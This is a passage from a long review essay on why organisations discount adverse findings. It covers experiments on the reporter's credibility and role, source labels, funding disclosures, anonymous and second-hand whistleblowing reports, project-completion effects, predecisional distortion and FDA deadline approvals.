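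It is harder to say whether the students were right to consider the reporter's role. An auditor probably has training and access that a programmer lacks, which would make the auditor's warnings more accurate. But a programmer who raises a problem outside her duties may be risking her position, like the insider in the pump example. A manager who automatically prefers the auditor could therefore be discounting the more reliable of the two.

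The later study *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) combined a laboratory experiment with qualitative data. Participants disregarded the bad news when the reporter lacked credibility or did not have the job of reporting problems. Perceived relevance and perceived risk again mediated the reporter's effect on the decision. Sarens and Nuijten describe the result for role as only a partial confirmation. The study shouldn't count as a fully independent replication, because it shares an author and both manipulations with Cuellar's experiment.

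The reporter's gender could be a better test than credibility or role, because it has no obvious bearing on whether a software project is failing. Cuellar, Keil and Johnson reported in 2006 that it was a key factor in how relevant the message seemed. But Sarens and Nuijten, in their review, attribute that effect to the decision-maker's gender instead. Lee and colleagues did find that male decision-makers were more likely to ignore warnings, because they were more willing to take risks and less likely to perceive them. That tendency would affect any warning, whoever brought it. Until someone replicates the result for the reporter's gender, it is a weak basis for claiming that organisations discount women's findings.

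Cuellar's dissertation, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009), treats overruling a report as a form of deafness, so a student who fully believed the warning but thought a delay would do more harm would count as deaf. The relevance ratings come closer to measuring discounting than the launch decision does, although a warning can be relevant without being believable.

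The dissertation, which covers three experiments and a case study, also found causes that have little to do with the source. The deaf effect was more common when decision-makers overestimated their control over the project and when they saw their surroundings as highly political. Managers who are sure they can rescue a project may dismiss a warning no matter who gives it.

### Auditors as partners or opponents

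In Keil and Robey's interviews, several auditors stressed their relationship with managers, and one described approaching a troubled project as a team player instead of a policeman. *Collaborative partner or opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016) reports two experiments that tested this idea. Participants considered the warning more relevant, perceived a higher risk and were less willing to continue the project when they saw the messenger as a collaborative partner than when they saw the messenger as an opponent.

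This difference shrank when the experimenters described the possible outcomes as losses instead of gains. One plausible explanation is that people facing a loss tend to gamble on avoiding it, no matter who advises them not to. The difference grew when participants felt they had a lot of control over the project. Confident managers may feel free to choose which warnings to accept, and so may pay more attention to whether they like the messenger.

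A later pair of experiments used the same contrast and added a second treatment. In the main one, 88 American managers with an average of 18 years' work experience each played the owner of a software project at an insurance company. The company's internal auditor, Mr Johnson, had found serious problems and advised redirecting the project. The experimenters described him either as a trusted partner who helps project owners succeed or as an opponent who embarrasses them. In half the versions, he also said most of the manager's peers in the company redirect projects in these circumstances. Psychologists call such a statement about what other people do a descriptive norm.

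Both treatments, the norm and the partner label, made managers more likely to think that their peers would stop (0.28 each, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect relationship). Managers who thought so were less willing to continue (−0.24). The partner label also directly reduced their willingness to continue (−0.24).

If the groups were about equal in size, these figures imply that the partner label lowered managers' willingness to continue by about 0.6 standard deviations in total, while the statement about peers lowered it by about 0.14 through its effect on perceived peer behaviour. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 170 students at two Belgian universities, the corresponding figures were about 0.7 and 0.09. How managers regarded the auditor therefore mattered several times as much as one persuasive sentence in his message.

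The 88 managers were split across four versions, with only about 22 people in each, so the estimates are rough. Still, the managers' results agreed with the students', which is reassuring because a common objection to the deaf effect experiments is that their participants are undergraduates who have never run a project.

The wording of the labels is a more serious problem. The opponent version told participants that Mr Johnson was not to be trusted and added no value. Participants who gave his warning less weight were partly accepting what the experimenters had told them. A fairer test would describe an unfriendly auditor with an excellent record of accuracy. Causation may also run the other way in real companies, where repeatedly finding serious faults may make an auditor an opponent.

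The descriptive norm adds a claim about what other managers do, but does not change the source. The claim may be useful evidence if it is true, but it would be manipulation if Mr Johnson had invented it. The researchers also interviewed ten chief audit executives. Many had used such comparisons, and many warned that the method could backfire in a highly competitive organisation, where managers see their peers as rivals for promotion.

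### Rivals inside and outside the organisation

*Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge* (Menon, Thompson and Choi, 2006) compared how people value knowledge from rivals in their own organisation and from rivals at a competitor. In the first study, the more threatening a rival seemed, the more people avoided that rival's knowledge if the rival was internal, and the more they pursued it if the rival was external.

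In the second study, people expected to lose more personal status by using an internal rival's knowledge, which may explain why they valued it less. In the third study, both patterns weakened after self-affirmation, a procedure that gives people some other reason to feel good about themselves. This suggests that protecting their self-esteem was part of the motive, because the procedure should have made little difference if people had avoided the internal rival's ideas only because they thought them worse.

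If these results extend to technical findings, a manager might reject a fault report from the engineer competing for his job but accept the same report from a consultant. This is an extrapolation, because Menon and colleagues studied good ideas, not bad news. Accepting a colleague's warning gives the colleague credit, as adopting an idea does, but it also means admitting a fault in one's own work. The loss of status could well be greater with a warning, but the experiments did not test this.

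Other research on insiders and outsiders points in both directions. *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge* (2003) found a preference for outsiders' knowledge in two case studies and a survey of managers. Researchers have also described the opposite, "not-invented-here" syndrome, in which managers distrust ideas from outside. *The Double-Edged Sword of Endorsing External Ideas*, a summary from the organisational behaviour journal OBHDP, describes this tension and asks what explains it. An organisation that ignores an outside assessor therefore cannot blame a general human distrust of outsiders. Moving an assessor outside the organisation may make the assessment more or less likely to be heeded, depending on whom the assessor threatens.

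### The same text under another organisation's name

The software experiments changed a description of one imaginary person. Carey Doberstein, a Canadian political scientist, instead used real policy research and changed the organisation named as its author. He gave excerpts on the minimum wage and on income splitting, a tax policy, to policy analysts in the provincial government of British Columbia, who brief senior officials. The analysts rated each excerpt from "very credible" to "not credible at all". For half of them, Doberstein switched the named organisations but kept the text the same.

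Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* describes the results. A paper by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, received the lowest average rating of the minimum-wage texts when it was attributed to the institute. When the excerpt was attributed to University of Toronto academics, its odds of being placed in a higher credibility category rose by nearly 300%. For a paper by University of Toronto economists, those odds fell by 68% when it was attributed to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank.

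Changes in odds can sound larger than the corresponding changes in probability. An increase of nearly 300% multiplies the odds by almost four. If an analyst had a 50% chance of choosing a higher category under the think tank's name, the university's name would raise that chance to almost 80%. A 68% fall in the odds would lower a 50% chance to about 24%. These are still very large effects for a change of name.

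Doberstein (2016), in the conference paper *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, reports a wider version of the experiment with 701 analysts in four provinces. Academic research again received what he calls a credibility bonus, while research from think tanks and advocacy groups received a credibility penalty. The analysts in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland therefore reacted much as those in British Columbia had.

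Doberstein regards most think tank reports as advocacy, and he thinks analysts are prudent to sort them by source but perhaps do so too strongly. He also suspects that analysts scrutinise academics too little, since academics can leave inconvenient results unpublished. Because every analyst saw an author's name on the text, the swap cannot separate a penalty for think tanks from a bonus for universities.

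In *Who Said or What Said?*, Javdani and Chang (2019) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with 15 statements about economics. For each statement, they randomly showed each economist the name of a mainstream economist, the name of a less mainstream one, or no name. Replacing a mainstream name with a less mainstream one lowered agreement by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average, and did so for 12 of the 15 statements. Removing the mainstream name lowered agreement by more than a third of a standard deviation, and did so for all 15.

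Statements with a less mainstream name therefore did slightly better on average than statements with no name. If the unnamed version shows how the economists judged the content alone, they gave less mainstream authors a small bonus, not a discount, and mainstream authors a bigger bonus. In the peer-review experiment, by contrast, the little-known author did worse than an anonymous one. The unnamed version may be an imperfect baseline for the economists, however, because a statement without an author could look odd to someone who has just read several with authors.

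The economists did not think they behaved this way. When asked how people should evaluate a statement, 82% said by its content alone, about 18% said by its content and author together, and 0.5% said by its author alone.

Javdani and Chang also tested whether the economists were using names as reasonable clues to quality. They reasoned that losing a useful clue should make people less confident in their answers, but changing or removing the name did not change how confident the economists said they were. Experts should need the clue less than other economists, yet the names affected both groups about equally. The size of the effect also varied substantially with the economists' political orientation, which is hard to explain if they were all responding to the same objective differences in credibility.

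These tests make purely sensible updating less likely but do not rule it out. An economist can be just as confident disagreeing with an unnamed author as agreeing with a famous one. Many of the statements also concerned matters such as fairness and the role of government, which no later measurement will settle, whereas someone can check a fault report by restarting the pump.

One of Javdani and Chang's results suggests that readers rely less on names when they know the subject at first hand. When a statement in the survey described a serious gender gap in economics, men still reacted to the author's supposed ideology, but women showed no sign of doing so. Javdani and Chang suggest that women attended to the content because the subject affected them personally. If so, engineers who have worked with a component should care less than managers who have not about who reports a fault in it, though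 nobody seems to have tested this.

### Doctors and industry-funded trials

A drug company that pays for a trial of its own product has a clear stake in the result. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012), American doctors read summaries of invented trials that varied in both funding source and methodological rigour (high, medium or low). Readers can therefore see whether one factor outweighed the other in the doctors' judgements.

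Each of 269 specialists in internal medicine read three summaries about made-up drugs for high blood lipids, diabetes and angina. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, a summary could name the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as the funder, name one of the twelve largest drug companies, or mention no funder.

Both a trial's rigour and its funder affected doctors' judgements. Walsh (2012), reporting for the medical news service MedPage Today, says the odds of doctors being more willing to prescribe the drug were about three times higher for a highly rigorous trial than for one with low rigour. Doctors also considered company-funded trials less rigorous, had less confidence in them and were less willing to prescribe based on them. According to NEJM Clinician, they had the most confidence in a trial with NIH funding, of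 the three funding conditions.

The company's name thus lowered trust even in large, well-designed trials. According to the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard (2012), this worried the researchers, who thought that rigour, not the funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of a trial's credibility. Their objection is strongest where the summary discloses everything relevant about the method. If a company can bias a trial in ways that a summary does not reveal, its name is still informative, and some discount is reasonable even for a trial that looks rigorous.

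Two European experiments found no comparable effect. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 354 French general practitioners one each of 75 summaries of real company-funded trials, all with favourable conclusions. Some versions named the funder, some also listed the authors' financial ties to industry, and some mentioned neither. Compared with no disclosure, confidence in the conclusions on a scale from 0 to 10 was 0.2 points higher when the funder was named and 0.4 points lower when the authors' ties were also listed. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers had planned the experiment to detect a large effect, so it could have missed a small one.

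*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 395 Dutch psychiatrists about an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug. The average credibility score was 4.64 out of 10 with company funding and 4.76 without, and the difference was not significant. The same psychiatrists agreed strongly, at 8.0 out of 10, that a drug company can influence a study's results. They apparently did not apply this general belief to the report in front of them.

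The American doctors may have reacted more strongly because they knew what the experiment was about. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) notes that they knew the trials were invented and knew the researchers were studying funding disclosures. They also read three summaries each, so they could compare the labels. The French and Dutch doctors read one summary each and did not know the purpose. The countries, specialties and summaries also differed, so this is only one possible explanation. But it is a reason to expect a smaller discount when a busy reader reads a single report and nobody has drawn attention to its author.

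The Dutch experiment also varied the result of the trial. In one version the new drug beat the standard treatment and had few side effects. In the other it worked no better and had important side effects. This second version is the closest that the three drug-trial experiments come to an adverse technical assessment. Psychiatrists rated the unfavourable result as more credible than the favourable one (5.10 against 4.29). Tijdink and colleagues suggest that the psychiatrists knew favourable results are more likely to be published. The psychiatrists also had nothing invested in the new drug, unlike a project leader with a launch date, so the finding does not carry over to managers judging their own products, but it suggests that people have no general tendency to disbelieve bad news about a technology.

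### Anonymous reports to auditors

An organisation that sets up a confidential hotline needs to know whether anonymity makes a report less believable. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle-Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) should not count as evidence either way, because the journal retracted it in 2015. In the reported experiment, 83 experienced members of corporate audit committees supposedly assessed an allegation of false financial reporting. The reported results suggested that an anonymous whistleblower might be less effective than a named one.

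Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015) reprints the journal's reasons for the retraction. Bentley University, Hunton's former employer, had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. Hunton had also generated the data for the retracted paper, and when asked, he supplied nothing to support them. Rose had requested the retraction himself in July 2014, a day or two after receiving the university's report.

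The journal withdrew this paper although nobody had shown that its figures were false. It did so because of what investigators had learned about the person who produced the data and because he had given others no way to confirm them. The journal was justified in discounting the paper entirely because of its source.

*Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012), which Hunton did not co-author, provides separate evidence. Chief audit executives and their deputies evaluated reports of false accounting from either an anonymous or a named source, and found the anonymous reports significantly less credible. Some discount may be sensible, because an auditor cannot easily question an anonymous informant or check their record. But an informant may choose anonymity because the allegation is true and implicates powerful people.

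The executives found anonymous reports less credible, but they were inclined to investigate thoroughly whatever they thought of the source. They also rated allegations that someone had exploited substantial weaknesses in the company's controls as less credible, yet assigned more resources to investigating them. This can be reasonable, since an unlikely report of a serious weakness may deserve more work than a likely report of a small one. The investigation budget alone would not have revealed that the executives discounted anonymous reports.

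### Whether discounting made judgements less accurate

The better of these experiments leave little doubt that people can judge the same finding differently depending on its source. They provide much less evidence that this makes their judgements worse. In the software experiments, the researchers treated a decision to continue as the deaf effect, but the scenarios never established whether the auditor was right. Kesselheim and colleagues could compare the effects of funding and rigour on doctors' judgements, but they could not measure the accuracy of those judgements because the drugs were imaginary.

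Most of the experiments also relied on vignettes, short written descriptions of a situation that participants read once. Participants could not telephone the auditor, ask for the test data or have a second engineer repeat the restarts, so the description of the source may have mattered more than it would in a real dispute. Real managers, unlike the participants, sometimes stand to lose a bonus or a promotion by accepting a warning, which may make them discount it more. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate the discount in practice, and their results do not show which.

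The 105 participants in Cuellar's experiment were students, but this is less of a weakness than it seems because provincial analysts, economists and audit executives in other experiments also responded to names or to anonymity while doing tasks close to their ordinary work. None of the experiments had professionals judge adverse findings about a system they were responsible for.

To measure accuracy, a researcher could give experienced managers a set of past warnings whose outcomes investigators have established. Some copies would carry the real reporter's name, some a different name and some no name, and the researcher would count how often each group made the right decision. The group without names would not necessarily be the most accurate. Suppose that the careful evaluator and the alarmist from the pump example had each tested the same number of pumps, and that a delay meant a loss of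 20 units. A committee that knew who had raised each alarm would lose 15.5 units per alarm on average, compared with 20 units for a committee that did not. This advantage depends on knowing the reporters' error rates, and a committee that ranked the same two people by seniority could do worse than one that saw no names.

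## Experiments that change when the finding arrives

Experimenters find it harder to vary the date of a report than the name on it, because the product changes between dates. None of the studies cited here gave real decision-makers the same safety warning at different stages of a project, so none reproduces a decision like the one made the night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch. The closest experiments varied how complete a project was when bad news arrived, or whether people already favoured one option when they read the evidence.

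### Bad news about a nearly finished project

People become more willing to continue a project as it nears completion, which researchers call the completion effect. It is easy to confuse with the sunk-cost effect, in which people keep spending because they have already spent a lot. In one early scenario, a company had spent nine of its ten million dollars on a project that was 90% complete. Participants wanted to continue, but nobody could tell whether the money already spent or the project's near-completion had persuaded them.

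Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, separated the effect of money already spent from the effect of how close the project was to completion. They asked 582 business students to play the president of a company with $10 million budgeted for a material that would hide submarines from sonar. Different versions gave the amount already spent as $1 million, $5 million or $9 million, and put the project at 10%, 50% or 90% complete. Some versions left out one or both facts. Every student also learned that another company was selling a rival product, which was better and cheaper in half the versions and worse and more expensive in the other half.

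The students then gave the probability that they would spend the next million. It averaged 60% when the project was 10% complete, 64% at the halfway point and 72% when it was 90% complete. The amount already spent made no significant difference. In a second experiment, 226 students all heard that the rival product was superior. The average probability was 40% for a project that had barely begun and 58% for one that was nearly finished. Whether the company had spent $1 million or $9 million made little difference.

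These participants were students with nothing at stake, but Garland and Conlon (1998) found the same pattern among experienced bank managers, as well as among Chinese graduate students and MBA students, in *Too Close to Quit*. They again found no typical sunk-cost effect and argued that completion drove the pattern.

Other researchers, however, have found that sunk costs also matter. Moon (2001), in *Looking forward and looking back*, found that completion and sunk costs both increased commitment among 340 participants, and that the effect of each depended on the other. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 98 estimates from earlier research and found clear evidence of a sunk-cost effect. Some of those estimates come from decisions with no project to complete, such as whether to use a theatre ticket, so the completion effect cannot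 explain them all.

There is therefore strong evidence that completion matters, but it is doubtful that sunk costs have no effect in unfinished projects. A company that kept the accounts from its release committee might remove the influence of sunk costs but not that of completion, because the members would still know that the pump was nearly ready.

### Sensible and mistaken reasons to finish

A greater willingness to finish may be sensible. Suppose the rival product means the finished material would now earn only $3 million. A company that needs another $9 million to complete it should stop, and a company that needs another $1 million should finish. As in the cost-of-delay calculation for the pump, both companies can fully believe the bad news and still make different decisions.

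Conlon and Garland's experiments can't rule out this explanation. In the second, every version that mentioned a budget left $9 million unspent, but a student told that the project was 90% complete could reasonably assume that finishing it would cost much less.

Boehne and Paese (2000) varied the sales price of the finished project as well as its completion and sunk cost. Participants whose project was nearly complete often recommended finishing it even when this was economically unwise, while sunk cost had almost no effect. Some of the completion effect is therefore a mistake, but it may not involve discounting the low price, because a participant could accept that the price was too low and still want to finish.

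A better test for discounting is whether bad news makes less difference late in a project than early on. Conlon and Garland's first experiment allows this comparison because it gave some students good news about the competitor and others bad news. Averaged over all stages, the chance of spending the next million was 77% after good news and 54% after bad news. If students had given the news less weight near the end, this gap should have narrowed, but there was no significant interaction between the news and the stage of the project. Students with a nearly finished project were keener to continue whatever they heard, but they seem to have responded to the news about as much as the others did. With roughly 73 students for each combination of stage and news, the experiment could have missed a modest narrowing.

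Conlon and Garland also asked participants to rate the threat from the competitor on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 67 when the project was 10% complete and 58 when it was 90% complete. They suggest that, if the result holds up, enthusiasm about progress may interfere with a critical look at the competition. But a company about to launch probably has less to fear from a rival than one that has barely started. In the second experiment the difference was only about three points and not significant, so this is weak evidence that lateness changes how people judge a finding.

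### Reading evidence in favour of the leading option

Research on predecisional distortion measures more directly how people judge new information before they make a decision. People who lean towards an option tend to read the information as more favourable to it than it is.

In the usual experiment, participants compare two options, such as two restaurants, and receive one piece of information at a time. After each piece, they rate on a nine-point scale how strongly it favours one option or the other, and they say which option is now ahead. A baseline comes from other people, who rate the same information without a running preference. The distortion is how many points a participant's rating differs from the baseline in favour of the option that was already ahead.

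Suppose that people with no opinion about the pump rate the three failed restarts at 7, where 9 means that the information strongly favours delay. A committee member who is leaning towards release rates them at 6, so her distortion is one point. The rating from people with no opinion is the baseline, as the manuscript without a name was in the peer-review experiment.

This method can separate a change in judgement from a sensible response to how late the information arrives. Participants rate what the information implies, and acting on it is no harder late in the experiment than early. If their ratings differ from the baseline, they are reading the evidence differently.

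Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, gave some participants a prior preference for one option and let others develop a preference as they read. Both groups distorted new information in favour of the option they preferred. This distortion was larger than the distortion that occurs after a decision, when people try to feel better about their choice. *Predecisional distortion of product information*, which reports two experiments on consumer choices, found that it was roughly twice as large. A committee may therefore be no fairer to a late report before it votes than after.

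Professional training reduces the distortion but does not remove it. Russo, Meloy and Wilks (2000), in *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, found substantial distortion in both professions, and not much less in professional decisions than in others. Salespeople choosing between two restaurants moved their ratings by an average of 1.37 points. The auditors distorted significantly less than the salespeople. Holding people accountable for their decisions, much as a supervisor's review would, reduced distortion somewhat among the salespeople but did not reduce it among the auditors.

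Most of these experiments ask people to choose between two options, whereas a release committee usually has one product in front of it. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) extended the research to that situation in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*. They argue that people form an early impression of the option and then read later information as agreeing with it. The same bias could affect a trial, since Carlson and Russo found, according to the American Psychological Association, that students and prospective jurors distorted evidence towards whichever side they currently favoured.

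*Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* reports an experiment with 223 participants in which removing the repeated questions about which option was ahead did not significantly change the final choices. This is some reassurance that the questions do not create the bias, although nobody can measure the distortion itself without them.

Asking a committee to collect evidence on both sides may not help much either. In the three studies in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, people who had not yet chosen searched for information fairly evenly, but still judged what they found in favour of the option they preferred. The pump committee could request every test report and still interpret them all in favour of its preferred option.

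In Bayes' theorem, a committee's existing confidence in the pump belongs in the prior odds. If that confidence also lowers the likelihood ratio, the committee has counted it twice. Suppose a report deserves a ratio of 3. With a prior risk of 10%, the chance that the pump is unsafe rises to 25%, which is enough to justify holding the release even late, when a hold costs 20 units. If the members treat the ratio as 2, the chance rises only to 18% and they go ahead with the release. The size of this error is invented, because nobody can convert points on the nine-point scale into likelihood ratios.

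The same error would not change the decision about a very strong or a very weak report. The experiments on consumer choices used fairly equivocal information, so strong reports may also be harder to distort. A measured voltage below the memory chip's minimum leaves much less room for interpretation than a vague complaint from a nurse.

In these experiments, people discount findings that go against the option they already favour, whether the news is good or bad. A committee leaning towards delay would exaggerate a bad test result and play down a good one. Late warnings are at a disadvantage only because most organisations are leaning towards release by the time the warnings arrive.

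### Advice before and after an opinion

Experiments on advice suggest that it may not always be best for a tester to report before the committee has formed any opinion. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, compared people who made a provisional choice before seeing their advisers' recommendations with people who saw the recommendations first. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing Away from Representative Advice*, made a similar comparison in five studies of numerical estimation. People who saw the advice first gave fewer final answers close to it, and were more likely to judge it unfavourably, than people who had already written down their own estimate.

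One possible explanation is that people who start from somebody else's number feel they ought to adjust it, while people with their own number can accept the adviser's if it looks better. Someone estimating a quantity also has no favourite option to defend, unlike a committee that wants to release a pump. The result therefore doesn't contradict the research on distortion, but it does mean that people may not give a finding full weight even when it arrives first. A committee might do better to have each member write down a provisional estimate of the risk before reading the report.

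### Deadlines and the willingness to report

Timing can also affect whether people report a fault. Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, tested whether an approaching deadline makes people more willing to do so. Park's earlier dissertation, *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (2007), describes the design in detail.

Students played a software team member who had just found major defects in one of a product's two main modules and was wondering whether to tell the boss immediately. In half the versions the product was due in one month and the defects were urgent. In the other half it was due in twelve months and there was no particular hurry. The experimenters also varied whether the defective module was the student's own responsibility or an outside vendor's. They recruited 192 students and kept the 159 who passed a check on the scenario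 and finished the questionnaire.

Students who saw the matter as more urgent were more likely to think that someone should report the defects and that they were personally responsible for doing so. Those who felt responsible were more willing to report. Urgency had no significant direct effect on willingness. When the estimated effects at each step are multiplied together, a one standard deviation increase in perceived urgency was associated with an increase of about 0.12 standard deviations in willingness to report. The corresponding figure for being able to blame the vendor was about 0.26.

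The effect of urgency is small, though the two deadlines produced only a weak contrast in how urgent the students felt the situation was. Even those with twelve months left rated the urgency at about 5 out of 7, compared with 6.4 for those with one month. The analysis relates the students' ratings to one another and does not compare the two deadline groups' willingness to report.

Park and colleagues suggest that managers could encourage reporting by stressing how little time remains to correct defects. This advice depends on people who think a problem is serious also thinking that someone should report it. In *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, a replication study on reporting bad news, Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016) found that people who saw a project as riskier were not necessarily more likely to think its status ought to be reported.

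The person in charge may also react differently from the person who finds the defect. *The Consequences of Completion* reports three studies in which decision-makers were more willing to conceal negative information about a project when it was nearly complete. Both results could hold in the same company. Nine days before release, the pump's tester might be slightly more willing to report the failed restarts than a year earlier, while the supervisor who summarises her report might be more willing to leave them out.

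## Records of many findings, and surveys of the people who report them

The experiments on source and timing cannot show how often working organisations set findings aside. Disaster inquiries cannot show this either, because they examine only cases that ended in disaster. Welch and Penman (2021) similarly argue in *The Value & Storytelling of Compliance Data* that most people know whistleblowing from court cases and news stories, which leave out the reports that companies dealt with quietly.

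A fairer sample would include every report or decision, whatever happened next. Researchers have studied two large records that come close: reports to US companies, which can be compared by source, and drugs the FDA approved, which can be compared by date.

### Two million reports to companies

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, two accounting professors, analysed more than two million internal reports of misconduct and other problems, made at over 1,000 publicly traded US companies between 2004 and 2017. NAVEX Global, which sells hotline systems, gave them access to the anonymised records. The main outcome they measured was whether management substantiated a report, meaning it accepted the allegation as correct.

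Stubben and Welch compared first-hand reports, from people who took part in an event or saw it, with second-hand ones. According to Radical Compliance's *Study* (2019), a report counted as second-hand if the reporter had heard about the problem from somebody else or had come across evidence by accident. At the pump company, the tester who restarts the pump has first-hand knowledge, while a technician who finds her results in a shared folder and calls the hotline has only second-hand knowledge.

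In the company records, Stubben and Welch found that managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate a second-hand report than a first-hand one. Many people assume that second-hand reports are worse, and at least one public body wrote that assumption into its paperwork. In their CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?*, Stubben and Welch report that an earlier form from the inspector general of the US intelligence agencies stated that he needed reliable first-hand information to find an urgent concern credible.

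Second-hand reports were a minority. According to Welch in CFO, among reports where the researchers could tell how the reporter knew about the matter, 44.3% came from people directly involved, 20.6% came from first-hand witnesses, and just under 15% were second-hand.

Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025), a later summary of the research, gives a larger difference, with managers nearly twice as likely to substantiate second-hand reports. The two figures could describe the same gap, one as a ratio of rates and the other as a ratio of odds. If managers substantiated 35% of first-hand reports, a rate 47.7% higher would be about 52%. The odds would then be 0.54 for first-hand reports and 1.07 for second-hand ones, a ratio of almost exactly two. The 35% is an assumption, and the later analysis may instead have used different comparisons or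 controls. Both figures show that managers substantiated second-hand reports more often, but 47.7% is safer to quote because the researchers have published it under their own names.

### Three explanations for the gap

Managers decide which reports to substantiate, so the gap in substantiation rates could reflect the quality of the reports or the way managers treated them. The original paper concluded only that management "views many secondhand reports as credible", in a passage quoted in Whistleblowers Blog's *Study secondhand whistleblower reports are reliable* (2019). Welch's article in CFO went further and equated a higher chance of substantiation with greater credibility.

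One explanation is that second-hand reporters filter out weak complaints. Employees may report a trivial grievance of their own, such as a colleague moving their stapler, but they are unlikely to report someone else's. Compliance officers told Welch that second-hand reporters usually do some checking before they come forward, and that people affected by serious misconduct sometimes stay silent because they fear retaliation.

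The second half of this argument needs an extra assumption, because fear lowers the average quality of first-hand reports only if it deters true reports more than false ones. The insider in the pump example also suffers for reporting, yet her alarms are the most accurate. The assumption is plausible for company hotlines, since a bookkeeper who helped to falsify accounts has far more to fear from reporting than an employee with a trivial complaint.

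Another explanation is that the two groups report different things. First-hand reports more often concern harassment, discrimination and other personnel matters, while second-hand reports more often concern accounting and business integrity. Investigators may be able to check an accounting allegation against documents, but a harassment complaint may come down to one person's word against another's.

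Differences in subject could produce a gap of this size on their own. Suppose managers substantiate 30% of personnel reports and 60% of accounting reports, whoever makes them. If personnel matters account for 90% of first-hand reports and 40% of second-hand ones, the overall rates will be 33% and 48%. Second-hand reports would then appear 45% more likely to be right, even though they were no better on either subject. Statistical controls can adjust for broad categories, but complaints in the same category may still differ in how easy they are to prove.

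More recent figures confirm that substantiation rates vary considerably with the subject of the report. In NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026), companies substantiated more than half of the reports in only nine of 24 categories. The highest rate was 83%, for imminent threats to people, animals or property, compared with 56% for global trade. The imminent-threat category is probably the closest to an adverse technical assessment, though it would also include threats of violence. NAVEX has an interest in showing that hotline reports are valuable, but that is more reason to doubt the overall substantiation rate than the differences between categories.

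The remaining explanation is that managers trust second-hand reporters more and treat their reports accordingly. *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024) combined the company records with a series of experiments. Managers found second-hand reports more credible because they believed that people would pass on only legitimate concerns, whereas they assumed that an employee making a first-hand report might be acting out of self-interest. According to Harvard Business Review, managers claimed to trust first-hand reports more.

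Such beliefs could affect the investigation as well as the first impression. Daniel Garen, a former compliance officer at Danaher and Siemens, told Stubben and Welch that he knows there is a problem when a second-hand report comes in. He may be right, but an investigator who starts with that belief will probably look harder for confirmation. Suppose that managers receive 1,000 first-hand and 1,000 second-hand reports, that half of each are true, and that managers never substantiate a false one. If they look hard enough to confirm 90% of the true second-hand reports but only 60% of the true first-hand ones, they will substantiate 450 second-hand reports and 300 first-hand ones. Second-hand reports would then appear 50% more likely to be right, even though the two groups were equally accurate.

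Lawsuits and fines offer a check that does not depend on managers' judgement. Welch reports in CFO that companies with more second-hand reports from employees had fewer lawsuits and lower settlements the following year, and that those with more second-hand reports from outsiders had fewer and smaller government fines in later years. He says the researchers did not find this association for first-hand reports, although Whistleblowers Blog describes the benefit as applying to both kinds.

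This is fairly weak evidence that second-hand reports contain useful information. Accounting and regulatory problems tend to lead to large fines, so the subject of the reports could again explain the difference. Companies whose employees report problems that do not affect them personally may also be better run in other ways.

The experiments therefore show more reliably than the two million records whether a report's source changed managers' judgements. They suggest that managers discount a report when they think the reporter has a personal stake in it, even though that person was closest to the event. Such discounting may be sensible for complaints about colleagues, where the reporter often wants a promotion or a manager's dismissal. It would make much less sense for a report from a contract tester, who gains nothing from three failed restarts and could lose her next contract by reporting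 them.

Welch and Penman also report, from the same records, that less detailed reports were more likely on average to be substantiated. One reason may be that first-hand reporters, whose reports managers substantiated less often, could describe more of what had happened to them. Managers would be wrong to apply this pattern to technical findings, which need detail so that another engineer can repeat the test.

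### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Company hotline records contain little evidence about timing. The best-known evidence comes from the FDA, which has worked to deadlines since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Under the act, drug companies pay fees that fund the agency's reviews, and in return the agency must finish nine in ten reviews on time. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant advance or treat a condition with no satisfactory alternative. For standard drugs it was 12 months at first and 10 months from 1997.

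In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his co-authors Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, a prominent notice of serious risk on its label.

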